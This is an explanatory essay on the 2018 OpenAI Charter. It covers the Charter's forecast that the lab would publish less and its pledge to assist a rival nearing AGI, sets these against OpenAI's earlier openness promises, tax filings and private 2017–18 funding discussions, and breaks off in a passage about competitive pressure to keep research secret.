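# The 2018 OpenAI Charter: its forecast of less publishing and its pledge to assist a rival

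## What the Charter is and what it says

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of principles from OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence laboratory now best known for ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines Wiki. It sets out how OpenAI would behave while it and others tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for now can mean machines that do most human work better than people do. Two passages are unusual for a research laboratory. OpenAI forecast that it would publish less of its research over time, and it pledged to stop competing with a suitable rival and help it if that rival came close to AGI first.

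Despite the Charter's name, the legal document that created OpenAI is its certificate of incorporation, which is worded differently.

### OpenAI in April 2018

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that had no pressure to earn a return and would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's later account, Musk left in late February 2018, before the Charter appeared.

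Nine days after the release, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described the laboratory's work to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) lists new algorithms and their code, tools for other researchers, policy work, AI safety research, and a system that could beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2. That June, Brockman told two other House subcommittees that the organisation had three arms, for capabilities (making AI systems able to do more), safety and policy (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*).

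OpenAI was a small organization. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that it spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, and that almost all its income came from donations. DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had expenses of £333.8 million ($433 million) in 2017, according to Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*. That was about fifteen times OpenAI's spending that year. DeepMind had around 700 employees in 2017, while OpenAI had 52 in its first full year, as Inverse reported.

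The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), a report on the new Charter, credited OpenAI with over $1 billion in funding. Backers had promised that sum at the launch, when OpenAI expected to use very little of it for some years. But the donations in its filings for 2016, 2017 and 2018 total only about $97 million.

### What publishing means in machine learning

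A machine learning laboratory can publish papers, code, data or weights, and it can release some of these while holding back others. A paper describes a method and reports how well it worked. Code saves other people from rebuilding the method from that description. Data are the examples the system learned from. Weights are the numbers the system learned, and they are in effect the finished product, because anyone who has them can run and modify the system without paying to train it again.

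The Charter refers to "traditional publishing" without defining it. Given the habits of the field in 2018, the phrase most likely means research papers with enough of the method, code or data for others to repeat the result. A paper can reveal a good deal even if the model's weights are withheld, since a reader with enough computers and patience can repeat the work. Releasing only the weights lets anyone use a system that few outsiders could have made.

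Companies gave so much away partly because of academic custom. Many of their researchers came from universities, where careers depend on publishing, and a laboratory that forbade papers would have had trouble hiring them. Such researchers were scarce and expensive. Inverse reported that the top names could easily command seven-figure pay, and OpenAI, though a nonprofit, paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016. Publishing also brought a laboratory free scrutiny of its results, and a widely used tool could set the standard by which others compared theirs. OpenAI's Gym, a free software library from 2016, did this for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. It gave researchers a standard set of tasks for testing their programs, so that one group could reproduce another's figures.

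The results of this sharing were clear by 2018. Clark told the subcommittee that a record-setting system in 2012 correctly identified the object in an image about 85 percent of the time, and that five years later the figure was around 98 percent. Clark added that much of the technology behind this and similar advances was in the public domain and ran on widely available hardware. Clark also warned that such software spreads easily to people with bad intentions, and that the usual means of controlling a dangerous technology do not seem to fit it.

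### The preamble and the definition of AGI

OpenAI introduces the Charter as the result of two years' work on its strategy, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation, and concedes that the timing of AGI is uncertain. It then gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) found in the nonprofit's filings that its earlier stated goal, in 2016 and 2017, was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. A laboratory can advance a technology by doing good research, but ensuring that the technology benefits everyone is a much larger undertaking that also depends on what other laboratories do.

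The Charter's preamble states that OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The pledge to assist a rival would make little sense without that second part, because an organisation that could succeed only by building AGI first could hardly promise to stop competing.

OpenAI defines AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman gave Congress the same definition, word for word, two months after the Charter came out. The test is economic, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or reasoning as people do. The Next Web nevertheless moved from the Charter to "sentient AI" within a few paragraphs. The test is also demanding, because the systems must do better than people at most valuable work with little supervision.

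The definition gives no way to tell when somebody has met it. OpenAI did not specify whether physical labour counts, how large a majority "most" is, or who decides. This did little harm in a statement of principles, but it became awkward once a contract depended on the term. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces a term in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft under which Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse when AGI arrived. A 2023 agreement reportedly equated AGI with systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, a very different measure from the Charter's. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they agreed new payment terms that run regardless of technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause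 was dead. The Charter's definition, on which the pledge to assist a rival depends, did not change during this period.

### The four headings

Eight principles follow the preamble, two under each heading.

**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It says its primary fiduciary duty, the kind of loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary, is to humanity. It also says it will probably need substantial resources, and will try to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could interfere with benefiting everyone.

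Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to press the rest of the field to adopt it. This section also contains the assist pledge, which some sources call "merge and assist". OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but it gives an example of a triggering condition, which would put the pledge into effect: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It does not define "value-aligned", which presumably describes a project whose aims are close enough to OpenAI's own to deserve the help.

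**Technical leadership.** OpenAI argues that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to affect how AGI changes society. It also says it expects AI to have broad effects on society well before AGI, and that it intends to lead in the areas closest to its mission and expertise. This principle is in some tension with the previous one, because a laboratory that insists on being at the front adds to the race it fears. The two are consistent only if OpenAI means to lead until a project it trusts is about to succeed, and then to stop competing.

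**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI promises to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods that help society on the way to AGI. In April 2018 this included publishing most of its AI research. The Charter ends with a forecast that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important.

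### Commitments, beliefs and expectations

The eight principles do not bind OpenAI equally, although the preamble introduces them all with the words "we commit". Four of them contain the word "commit" or "committed": those on the use of influence over AGI, on safety research, on assisting a rival and on public goods. A few sentences are promises without the word, such as the one about cooperating with other institutions. Others are opinions, which cannot be kept or broken, such as OpenAI's beliefs that AI will matter before AGI does and that advocacy alone would be insufficient.

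The Charter's remaining statements are two predictions OpenAI made about itself. It expected to need a lot of money and to publish less.

The assist pledge is thus a commitment, while the publishing forecast is an expectation. If a project fitting the description had come within two years of probable success and OpenAI had kept competing with it, OpenAI would have broken its word. If OpenAI had kept publishing nearly everything, its forecast would have been wrong, but it would not have breached the Charter. Publishing less would confirm the forecast, which is less significant than keeping a promise.

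The distinction between the Charter's forecast and its pledge is not sharp. OpenAI decides what it publishes, so a reader in 2018 could fairly have taken the forecast of less publishing as notice of a policy. The forecast also left in place the commitment just before it, so OpenAI would still be committed to providing public goods of some kind, however little it published. The pledge to assist a rival is less firm than the word "commit" suggests, because OpenAI wrote only that a typical triggering condition "might be" the one it gave.

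### The text since 2018

OpenAI has not changed the Charter's wording, though the organisation itself has changed a great deal. Clark attached a copy of the Charter to the April 2018 testimony, and its principles match, word for word, those on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Willison found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. The footer of OpenAI's announcement *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, dated 12 November 2026, still links to "Our Charter".

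- **December 2015:** OpenAI starts work as a nonprofit.
- **April 2018:** It publishes the Charter.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, a company with a cap on investors' profits.
- **November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman, who returns five days later.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI reaches the deal with two state attorneys general that, as the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* recounts, leaves the nonprofit in control of a new for-profit public benefit corporation.
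- **April 2026:** Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out five new principles, and the Charter stays online.

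## How the Charter changed the 2015 promise of openness

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a laboratory that would share its work. A little over two years later, it said in the Charter that it expected to share less. How big a change this was depends on which statement of the original promise is used for comparison, because OpenAI's founders had described the plan in several places, in terms that ranged from guarded to absolute.

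### What OpenAI promised at the start

The legal version of the promise is the most guarded. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. A copy accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which went to California's charity regulator. In the certificate, OpenAI promises to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open-source software is to release its code under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. "Seek to" commits OpenAI only to trying, and the certificate includes no test for "when applicable" and names nobody to decide.

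OpenAI promised more openness in its 2015 launch announcement than in the Charter. It said that researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Encouragement is weaker than a duty to release everything, because it leaves the choice to the researcher or the laboratory. The statement on patents was an explicit promise. A patent already makes an invention public, so OpenAI was presumably offering to give up its right to stop others from using its inventions.

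The announcement also said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that people should have it as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day after the launch, quotes that sentence with the ending "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the version on OpenAI's website today, and it was already missing when the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the sentence in *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December 2015. OpenAI may have cut the word within days, or two versions may have circulated, but either way some of the first readers saw a safety condition in the promise.

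Altman made the strongest promise of openness, in an interview that he and Musk gave the journalist Steven Levy for the launch. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", rather than only by a company like Google. He then added, in the passage Alexander reproduces, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Altman attached no condition to this answer, even though Levy had asked about superhuman AI rather than harmless early research.

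### The argument for giving AI to everyone

Levy raised the objection that if anyone could use OpenAI's technology, so could "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and can together contain those who are not, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI far more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

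Openness therefore had a protective purpose in 2015. If OpenAI published its methods, many groups could build systems of about the same ability. No company would then be far ahead of the others, and anyone who attacked with AI would face defenders with equally good AI. In March 2016, Brockman drafted a version of this argument for a fact checker at Wired magazine. The draft is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of emails. Brockman wrote that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, but "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

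The argument depends on two assumptions, and Alexander attacked both within a week of the launch. The first is that AI improves slowly enough for many groups to keep pace with one another. If a system could go from animal-level ability to far beyond human ability in a few weeks, whoever ran it first would decide the outcome before anyone else's AI could respond. The second is that people can control such systems. If control requires long, careful testing, publishing the design lets the least careful group in the world skip the tests. Alexander granted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, but doubted that those conditions held.

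### The early qualifications

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, qualified Altman's absolute version later that December. Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, asked him what OpenAI would do if it found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy compared the case to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that had recently led scientists to hold a conference on its ethics. "We are not obligated to share everything," he said, and conceded that the company's name was in that sense a misnomer, but he said the spirit of the company was to share by default.

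A default of publishing is weaker than a duty to publish, but it still means that anyone who wants to withhold work needs a special reason. Karpathy also thought this default set OpenAI apart from companies. In his view, software tools such as Google's TensorFlow were "tiny specks" of those companies' research, and a company had little incentive to share results that others could build on.

In January 2016 the research team answered questions on Reddit, and Futurism published a selection. Asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into tension, Brockman replied that the only goal OpenAI considered immutable was its mission of advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and that "everything else is a tactic that helps us achieve that goal." He said the best tactic for the time being was to be quite open. He could already imagine exceptions, such as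 writing proprietary code for a company as part of an important collaboration, but expected them to be very rare. He said OpenAI would be transparent about any change of approach, unless transparency itself seemed unsafe, and would put safety first in an irreconcilable conflict.

Sutskever told the same audience that OpenAI would be extremely thoughtful about distributing any discovery that made malicious systems easy to build. He also said that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible. This differs from what most readers would have taken the name to mean, since a laboratory can share the fruits of a method and keep the method secret. That same month, Sutskever replied by email to a message that linked to Alexander's essay. He told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk answered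 "Yup".

The founders had discussed limits on openness before the launch. In June 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 do not contain it. Such a rule would have shown outsiders that some work might stay private, and who would decide.

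OpenAI had already moved closer to the Charter's publishing forecast before the Charter appeared in April 2018. On an undated About page from when it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

### The old wording and the new

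Side by side, the texts differ as follows.

| Subject | 2015 to early 2018 | The Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | To "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| What people should get | AI itself, broadly and evenly | "Broadly distributed benefits" |
| Research | Strong encouragement to publish papers, blog posts and code | Publication of most research "today", and less in future |
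| Open-source technology | An aim, "when applicable" | No mention |
| Patents | Shared with the world | No mention |
| Grounds for secrecy | Safety, and never "private benefit" | "Safety and security concerns" |
| Protection against concentrated power | Many people with similar AI | OpenAI's commitment not to enable uses that "unduly concentrate power" |
| Money | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | A probable need for "substantial resources" |

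Some of this change came before the Charter. In a June 2016 post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as making safe AI and spreading "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible. Six months earlier, it had wanted to spread AI itself. People who receive only a technology's benefits depend on someone else to choose what those benefits are, instead of deciding for themselves what to do with the technology. A free chatbot with secret weights and training methods could meet the 2016 aim but hardly the 2015 one. The Charter keeps the word "broadly" but drops "evenly".

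The larger change is that the Charter's last paragraph commits OpenAI to providing public goods in general and mentions publishing only as a current example, with the words "Today this includes". OpenAI can therefore change which goods it provides. Suppose its researchers find a much better way to train a language model, and also write a paper on testing such models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI would publish both under Karpathy's default unless somebody made a case against one of them, but under the Charter it could release only the paper on testing and still have provided a public good.

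Brockman's remark about tactics explains why this was possible. If openness is a means to the mission, OpenAI owes it only while it serves the mission, and OpenAI decides when it no longer does. The Charter sets out no procedure for that decision. It omits the "formal processes" of the About page and the promise never to keep information private for private benefit. The Charter gives only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, and elsewhere it promises to minimise conflicts of interest. But it contains nothing as direct as the old promise, which a reader could have cited against OpenAI if they suspected a commercial motive for some future secret.

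OpenAI also needed a new way to guard against concentrated power. Under the 2015 plan, wide access would have restrained everyone, including OpenAI, because others would have had tools about as good if the laboratory went astray. OpenAI still had this worry in 2018, but it responded with promises about its own behaviour instead of a check that outsiders could exercise.

The pledge to assist a rival also departs from the 2015 argument for having many AIs. Musk had told Levy that the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that "probably many is good". A laboratory that stops competing and joins the project nearest to AGI leaves fewer independent projects when, on the 2015 argument, their number would matter most. By 2018 OpenAI feared a careless race, which is more likely when there are many roughly equal competitors.

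The Charter omits OpenAI's earlier argument for openness without refuting it. There was a decent case for dropping the argument. Published methods most help the people who already have the most computers, so open papers alone would never have given the public AI as strong as Google's. The new arrangement has a different weakness, since it protects people only if OpenAI behaves well.

### What the tax returns show

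American nonprofits state their mission in an annual tax return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and noted that the statement has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. In the first two returns, OpenAI ended its statement by saying it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community, and that "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It had used nearly the same words, without "openly", in the June 2016 post, and it used them again in the California registration, which the regulator received in August 2017.

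The return for 2018 omits the whole sentence. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a summary of the filing, shows that an officer signed it on 15 November 2019, nineteen months after the Charter and eight months after the announcement of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company. The deletion is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI saw itself in late 2019 than of what it meant when it wrote the Charter in April 2018. In the same return, OpenAI listed the Charter first among the year's accomplishments and reported no change to its governing documents, so the certificate still contained its line about open-source technology after the Charter forecast less publishing.

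Later edits moved further from the idea of a shared effort. Willison found that in the filing for 2021, OpenAI no longer wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and aimed to develop and deploy it itself. The new aim, unlike the old one, did not require OpenAI to tell others how to build the technology. The filing for 2022 added the word "safely". The filing for 2024 cut the statement to one sentence, the Charter's mission without its definition of AGI. This removed the references to distributing benefits widely and evenly and to being free from any need for a financial return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had been in every filing before the one for 2024, but the filings before 2022 had only the phrase "safe AI technology".

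### How readers took it in 2018

Packt Hub, a news site for software developers, concluded that transparency would clearly be key to OpenAI's idea of safe AI, and did not treat the Charter as a retreat from openness. It read the cooperative passages as a way to keep AI from becoming a secretive corporate arms race. It quoted the forecast of less publishing, called it perhaps even more interesting, and took it as tacit recognition of a tension between innovation and ethics. Its writer also wondered how easily an organisation could do cutting-edge work while taking part in conversations about safety.

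Packt Hub mistakenly reported in that article that OpenAI would publish its "most recent AI research", an error that shows how strong OpenAI's reputation still was. OpenAI had written that it was currently publishing *most of* its research, which described its practice in 2018 and allowed for exceptions even then.

The Charter partly satisfied critics of the 2015 plan. Alexander had ended his critique by hoping that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". The Charter admitted that some results should stay private, but it did not set out a process for deciding which.

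### An old condition or a withdrawn promise?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the Charter only made more prominent a condition that had always existed. The certificate included the words "when applicable", and at least one version of the launch announcement included "safely". Within two weeks of the launch, Karpathy denied any obligation to share everything, and Brockman and Sutskever later explained the point in answer to questions on Reddit. The timing also supports this argument. OpenAI first received assets on 7 January 2016, according to its California registration, so practically all donations, as opposed to pledges, arrived in or after the month in which Brockman called openness a tactic. Musk, who later sued OpenAI, approved Brockman's draft for Wired, which included the statement that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology".

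Brockman had also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about changes of approach, and OpenAI kept that promise by announcing in advance that it expected to publish less. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois took much the same position years later, telling reporters that the mission and goals had stayed constant while how OpenAI pursued them had evolved.

The opposing case is that OpenAI had made a much firmer statement about openness to the IRS. Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. In it, OpenAI described regularly sharing its research with the general public as "central to the mission", and said it would release its software under open-source licences and intended to make its research freely available. The application is dated 1 September, eight months after Brockman had put openness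 among the tactics. It is hard to see how the same practice could be both central to the mission and replaceable whenever the mission required. OpenAI did tell the IRS that it would keep ownership of its intellectual property, but it could own its software and still license it to everyone.

Recruits had perhaps the best claim to have relied on the promise. While drafting the announcement, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and Brockman thought it most important that the message appeal to researchers. Some of them gave up a great deal of money. According to an email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founding team's salaries were $275,000 plus stock, and one member, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory. Nobody can say how much of that gap the freedom to publish made up for. Karpathy, who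 had got into trouble at companies for sharing too much, told Fan that the freedom was something to "really, really enjoy".

OpenAI's early caveats show that it never consistently told the public it would release everything, and a careful reader knew by January 2016 that it might hold back a dangerous discovery. The Charter therefore broke no unconditional promise except Altman's to Levy, which it plainly contradicts.

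The earlier caveats, however, covered only exceptions. Karpathy was thinking of a single game-changing algorithm, and Brockman described rare departures from openness, each justified by an exceptional benefit. In the Charter, OpenAI expected a general decline in publishing, without saying how large, and omitted the assurance that it would never withhold work for private benefit. A researcher who joined in 2016 after reading every caveat could still have expected nearly all of the laboratory's work to be published, but that expectation was no longer reasonable after April 2018.

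## How the Charter was drafted while new funding was being planned

By the time OpenAI said in April 2018 that it expected to publish less and to need substantial resources, its leaders had spent nine months looking for the money, largely in private. Many of their emails, including a draft of the Charter, became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies to it.

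### Who wrote it

OpenAI did not name the Charter's authors or the people inside and outside the organization who gave feedback on it. The two years of work that OpenAI mentions in the preamble would have begun in the spring of 2016, when the laboratory was a few months old. OpenAI was probably counting the time it spent developing the ideas, since the earliest version of the text in the *OpenAI Email Archives* dates from a week before the release.

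Dario Amodei's contribution is the best documented. Amodei, a researcher, joined from Google in mid-2016 and later left to co-found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by Amodei and Sutskever, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The material included more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary of the article, the notes show Amodei advocating the assist pledge.

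Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 article that To Vima republished, add that Amodei was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to the Charter, discussed it on a podcast. Amodei is hardly a neutral witness on this, since he runs a competitor and has attacked Altman repeatedly. But notes from the time are better evidence than a later grievance, and the claim that he argued for one clause is modest.

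Brockman also had some part in the Charter. On 31 January 2018 he sent Musk a list of what OpenAI must do to keep "the moral high ground", which he called its biggest tool. Parts of the list resemble the Charter, which was published ten weeks later. Brockman wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and the Charter has "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a last-minute race, and the Charter includes the same concern about the late stages of AGI development. He also wanted people to see OpenAI as providing "public good to the research community", while in the Charter the public goods are for society.

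The first item on Brockman's list was "Try our best to remain a non-profit", but the Charter never mentions that OpenAI is a nonprofit. It also omits Brockman's hope that OpenAI's example would keep other laboratories "honest and open". His list contains no promise to help a competitor, which fits the report that Amodei pressed for the pledge. The closest item is "better red than dead", a Cold War slogan for preferring defeat to annihilation. But the email doesn't establish who wrote which sentence, because Brockman may have been borrowing from a draft that several people already shared.

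OpenAI's leaders did not trust one another much. Hagey and Jin report that in early 2018 Amodei agreed to stay only if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, and Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him as leader if he did a bad job.

### The draft that Musk saw

Altman emailed Musk the full text of the Charter at 1:54 p.m. on 2 April 2018, said OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later.

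OpenAI changed very little in the remaining week. It added the opening paragraph about two years of strategy, tidied the punctuation, and replaced "assiduously" with "diligently" in the promise to minimise conflicts of interest. The wording of the publishing forecast did not change, and the pledge to assist a rival changed only in a hyphenation and a numeral.

One edit did change the substance. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable *creative* work, and OpenAI removed "creative" before publication. Neither version is stricter in every case. A system that wrote, designed and did research better than people, but could not cook or lay bricks, might have met only the draft's definition, while one that took over most routine work but had no original ideas might meet only the published one. The assist pledge applies when a rival comes close to AGI,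 so the edit also changed, in principle, which rival would qualify. No email in the compilation explains the edit.

Musk's reply shows that he received the forecast of less publishing and raised no objection. It is weak evidence of anything more, because he had announced his departure in February and may not have read the draft closely. However, he was still technically on the board shortly before he replied. On 25 March Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reminded him of this and of the need to send a resignation backdated to 20 February.

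### The search for money

OpenAI was already planning new commercial funding in private while it drafted the Charter, which it published eleven months before it announced the capped-profit OpenAI LP.

In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The founders went ahead with a nonprofit anyway, but the price of computing later changed their minds. OpenAI (2024), in its statement *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year.

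Sutskever explained the reason to Musk that June. A large cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run many experiments at the same time. This was only a modest advantage, so a university could still compete with Google. New techniques now let the same cluster run a single experiment a hundred times bigger. In July Sutskever asked to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000. He estimated the purchase at up to $12 million and the running costs at $5–6 million over the next year, and expected spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI spent $28.7 million that year, so the first expansion was expensive but possible, while the later ones were far beyond its means.

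The discussion turned to OpenAI's legal form the next day. After meeting Musk on 13 July, Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman said that he and Sutskever agreed. His plan of 21 July had three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date.

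The plan failed in a dispute over control. According to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose on 15 September. Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever objected that the structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk broke off the talks and told them to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman gave the same reason in court, testifying that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI.

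In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the thought of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had driven their decisions and kept them from pressing Musk about control. OpenAI's leaders had also recently argued over a structure that would have concentrated power in one man. The Charter addresses both problems by promising to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders and not to enable undue concentrations of power.

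For a while they returned to the idea of funding the laboratory with donations. Zilis reported on 22 September that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. She also reported that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist on OpenAI's board, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. By then almost everyone at the laboratory had heard that the for-profit plan would not go ahead.

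That autumn, according to Hagey and Jin, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired told OpenAI's leaders that a nonprofit laboratory could coordinate the AI companies, and eventually help them and the US government towards an international regime for advanced AI. The Charter's hope for a "global community working together" is similar. Brockman thought OpenAI could use the adviser's idea to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason and considered quitting. People at OpenAI discussed selling AGI to governments only briefly.

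In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital token to the public. Zilis later described it as something like an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would presumably have paid early for computing time. Altman told Musk on 21 January that members of the safety team had many concerns about it, and that he would consult the whole staff but stress confidentiality. Ten days later Musk refused to support the sale, saying OpenAI would lose its credibility. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the same view, and that Altman was working on another structure.

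Zilis described that structure to Musk on 25 March. Four or five large corporations might invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI". She wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons", but did not specify access to what. If she meant OpenAI's technology, publishing research could have made the investment less attractive, because a company has little reason to pay for access to research that everybody gets free.

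Altman sent Musk the draft Charter eight days after that email. On 23 April, two weeks after the Charter's release, Zilis reported that Altman wanted to close a first funding round within four to six weeks. Most of the money would probably come from "Reid", evidently the investor Reid Hoffman. The round would use a "rather unique subsidiary structure" and give investors shares with a fixed maximum return.

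The drafters therefore wrote the Charter after they had begun planning the company but before it existed. They already knew they needed investors, but they had not settled the terms, and they had abandoned enough earlier plans that nobody could be sure this one would work.

### What "substantial resources" meant

By April 2018, Altman was planning to raise money from investors who would expect some return. This helps explain the Charter's phrase "needing to marshal substantial resources," which a reader at the time could have taken for a nonprofit's usual appeal to donors.

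"Marshal" covers donations, government grants and share sales equally well, so the sentence would be accurate whichever plan succeeded, and the public could not tell from it which plan OpenAI preferred. The promise about conflicts of interest in the same sentence reveals more, because a warning about "employees and stakeholders" whose interests might compete with humanity's is much more necessary in an organisation where some of those people own a share of the profits. Donors can bring conflicts of interest too, and Musk, who ran Tesla's own AI effort while co-chairing OpenAI, was an obvious case.

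The Charter doesn't say that OpenAI is a nonprofit, which fits the same reading. In January Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI should try to remain one, but in the same email he reported "very large appetite for investments" from the people he had talked to and only "appetite" for donations. A nonprofit that controls a profit-making subsidiary can more or less remain a nonprofit and take investments. The Charter stayed unchanged through the next year, which it could not have done if it had promised to forgo profit.

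The drafters could sincerely have believed that AGI would require billions and that written principles would restrain whatever company they set up to raise the money, so it does not follow that they wrote the Charter as cover for a sale. The journalist Karen Hao took a harsher view after spending three days at OpenAI's office for MIT Technology Review, an assignment described in The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). According to the news summary *OpenAI Under Fire*, Hao argued that the pursuit of funding led OpenAI ever further from its founding principles. The emails support her on timing, because the pursuit was well under way before April 2018, but they are mixed on motive. The safety team's doubts had some influence on the token plan, and the founders turned down Musk's terms even though he was their principal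 backer.

A jury heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about and supported the plans for a for-profit and had sued too late, and the jury sided with them within two hours. Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit but objected to how it came to overshadow the nonprofit. Both sides therefore accept that the founders were discussing the idea.

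### The competitive argument for secrecy

On the day Brockman sent his "moral high ground" list, he and Karpathy each wrote something about publishing that has no counterpart in the Charter. Karpathy, a founding researcher who had praised OpenAI's habit of sharing in 2015, now worked on AI at Tesla. That afternoon he had sent Musk a count of the papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83 and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leaders, telling them they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

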